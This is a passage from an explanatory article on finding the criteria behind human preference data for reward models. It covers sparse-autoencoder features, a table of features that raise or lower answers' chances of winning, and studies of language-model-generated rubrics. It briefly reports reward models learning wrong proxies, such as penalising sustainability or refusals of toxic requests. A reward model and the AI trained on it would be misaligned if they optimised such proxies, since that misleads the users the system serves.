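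2. The autoencoder learns 32 features and reconstructs each difference from about four of them.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the difference in words. Another model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't correlate significantly with its values.
4. A regression estimates how each feature changes an answer's chance of winning, with length held constant.

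The first three steps don't use anyone's choices, so developers can run them before paying raters. They show which preferences a dataset can measure. For example, if both answers in every pair take the same view of religion, adding raters won't reveal which view people prefer. In PRISM, a dataset with answers from 21 language models, the answers differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with a topic. In Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values, and the answers differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

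Across seven datasets, the named features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance. A reward model trained on the full text reached 0.766. On average, the features captured 67% of that model's improvement over chance and 84% of the improvement possible with the embeddings. Both percentages are relative to what a model could predict, so they don't show how much of all human preferences the features explain. The variation in people's choices that neither model predicted may reflect noise, hidden context or considerations that both missed.

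The researchers validated the descriptions in two further ways. Some raters in Community Alignment had explained their choices, and a language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features. Only 33.3% matched when random inactive features were used instead, so the comparison was lenient, but the difference was still large. Three outside machine-learning researchers also reviewed 47 features that predicted choices and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful.

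Some of the criteria would make poor targets for training:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 points |

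Movva and colleagues read the examples behind the sustainability result and found that the topic was usually irrelevant to the question. The result does not mean that the raters oppose sustainability, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centre or left. A reward model could still learn to penalise the topic even where it is relevant, much as the feeding robot's reward model learned the wrong measure of distance.

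On LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), many of the refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. The researchers reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (chance is 25%), with no measurable loss elsewhere.

The method can identify only considerations that the embeddings represent. Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics and coding questions partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. A list of criteria for those questions might have omitted correctness, the most important one. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) extracts features from a reward model and has GPT-4o describe them. This helps an engineer check what the reward model uses, but a consideration missing from the descriptions could be absent from the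 model or hard to describe.

### Whether a language model can replace the person

Language models are trained on text about far more situations than any one person has experienced, and fatigue doesn't limit how many features they can propose. They could, for instance, write the candidate lists that Merker and colleagues' robot queries depend on. *From Weights to Words* (2026) asks a language model to imagine a large, varied group choosing between two items and to list reasons for choosing each. Asking for reasons on both sides may bring up criteria that only a minority uses.

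People are also an imperfect source of missing considerations. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants, who had first said how much they cared about seven qualities, such as factuality and creativity. Several features the survey left out, such as answer length, layout and wording typical of refusals, were linked to the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the seven qualities were. Participants' comments on particular conversations were more informative. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, which their general priorities didn't predict.

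The most direct test of language models is *RubricBench*, in which Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had experts write the criteria that a good answer to each of 1,147 requests should meet. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of these criteria, and 54–76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'. The method that recovered the most started from general criteria chosen by people. The researchers then had language models choose between two answers to each request, with different sources of criteria:

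| Language model | No criteria | Its own criteria | Experts' criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

The models could apply most criteria when given them but often failed to come up with them on their own. One request asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts wanted an answer that asked for the rate. The automatic criteria covered the arithmetic, so an answer that assumed 3% scored higher. Generating 32 sets of criteria instead of four lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 48.0% to 46.8%.

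The benchmark overstates the problem for ordinary requests because the researchers selected difficult pairs, including many where the worse answer was longer or better formatted. The experts and the models also wrote their criteria without seeing the answers, though comparing two answers can suggest what is missing. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) do give the language model examples. They also have it write an answer that meets every current criterion, then ask a separate reviewer what the answer still lacks and turn the omissions into new criteria.

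With GPT-5.1, the resulting criteria came closer than any competing method's to ranking answers as experts' criteria did, but the average rank correlation was only 0.428, where 1 is perfect agreement. On *RubricBench* pairs with a clear difference in score, the criteria agreed with people 59.8% of the time. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the criteria.

*RubricRAG* (2026) reports that generated criteria for health questions capture the general intent but miss fine clinical detail. It also reports that the model does better when shown experts' criteria for similar questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) finds that adding generated criteria often makes a reward model less accurate, and lists missing criteria as a frequent type of failure (34.2%).

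Language models have difficulty predicting personal taste even when they receive the same material as people. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) compared simulated choices between designs with those of 2,073 people in 78 tasks. GPT-4.1 picked the same favourite as the people in 53% of tasks and GPT-5.2 in 65%. The models' reasons were generic and lacked the personal experience in people's explanations. All three researchers have an interest in this result because they work for a company that runs tests with real users. But *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) also found that agreement between language models and people differed greatly between domains. It was about 70% on a combined dataset but only about 30% on legal advice.

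Newer language models may recall more of the criteria that experts use, but some considerations depend on facts that general knowledge doesn't include. For example, someone may want a robot to carry cups quietly because a child is asleep next door. Peng and colleagues' prompt told the language model to base its answer on visible objects, so the model could hardly have proposed this feature. A language model may also lack the same distinction that the reward model lacks, especially if both come from the same base model. In that case, its failure to name a difference is poor evidence that none exists.

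Wrong suggestions do less harm than omissions if developers test each proposed feature against people's choices. They can label a set of pairs for the feature and keep it only if it improves predictions on other pairs, which would eliminate many irrelevant features. The test can't recover a feature that nobody proposed. To make omissions less likely, developers can show the language model pairs where people's choices differed from the reward model's predictions, and ask the people who made those choices to explain any pairs the language model can't.
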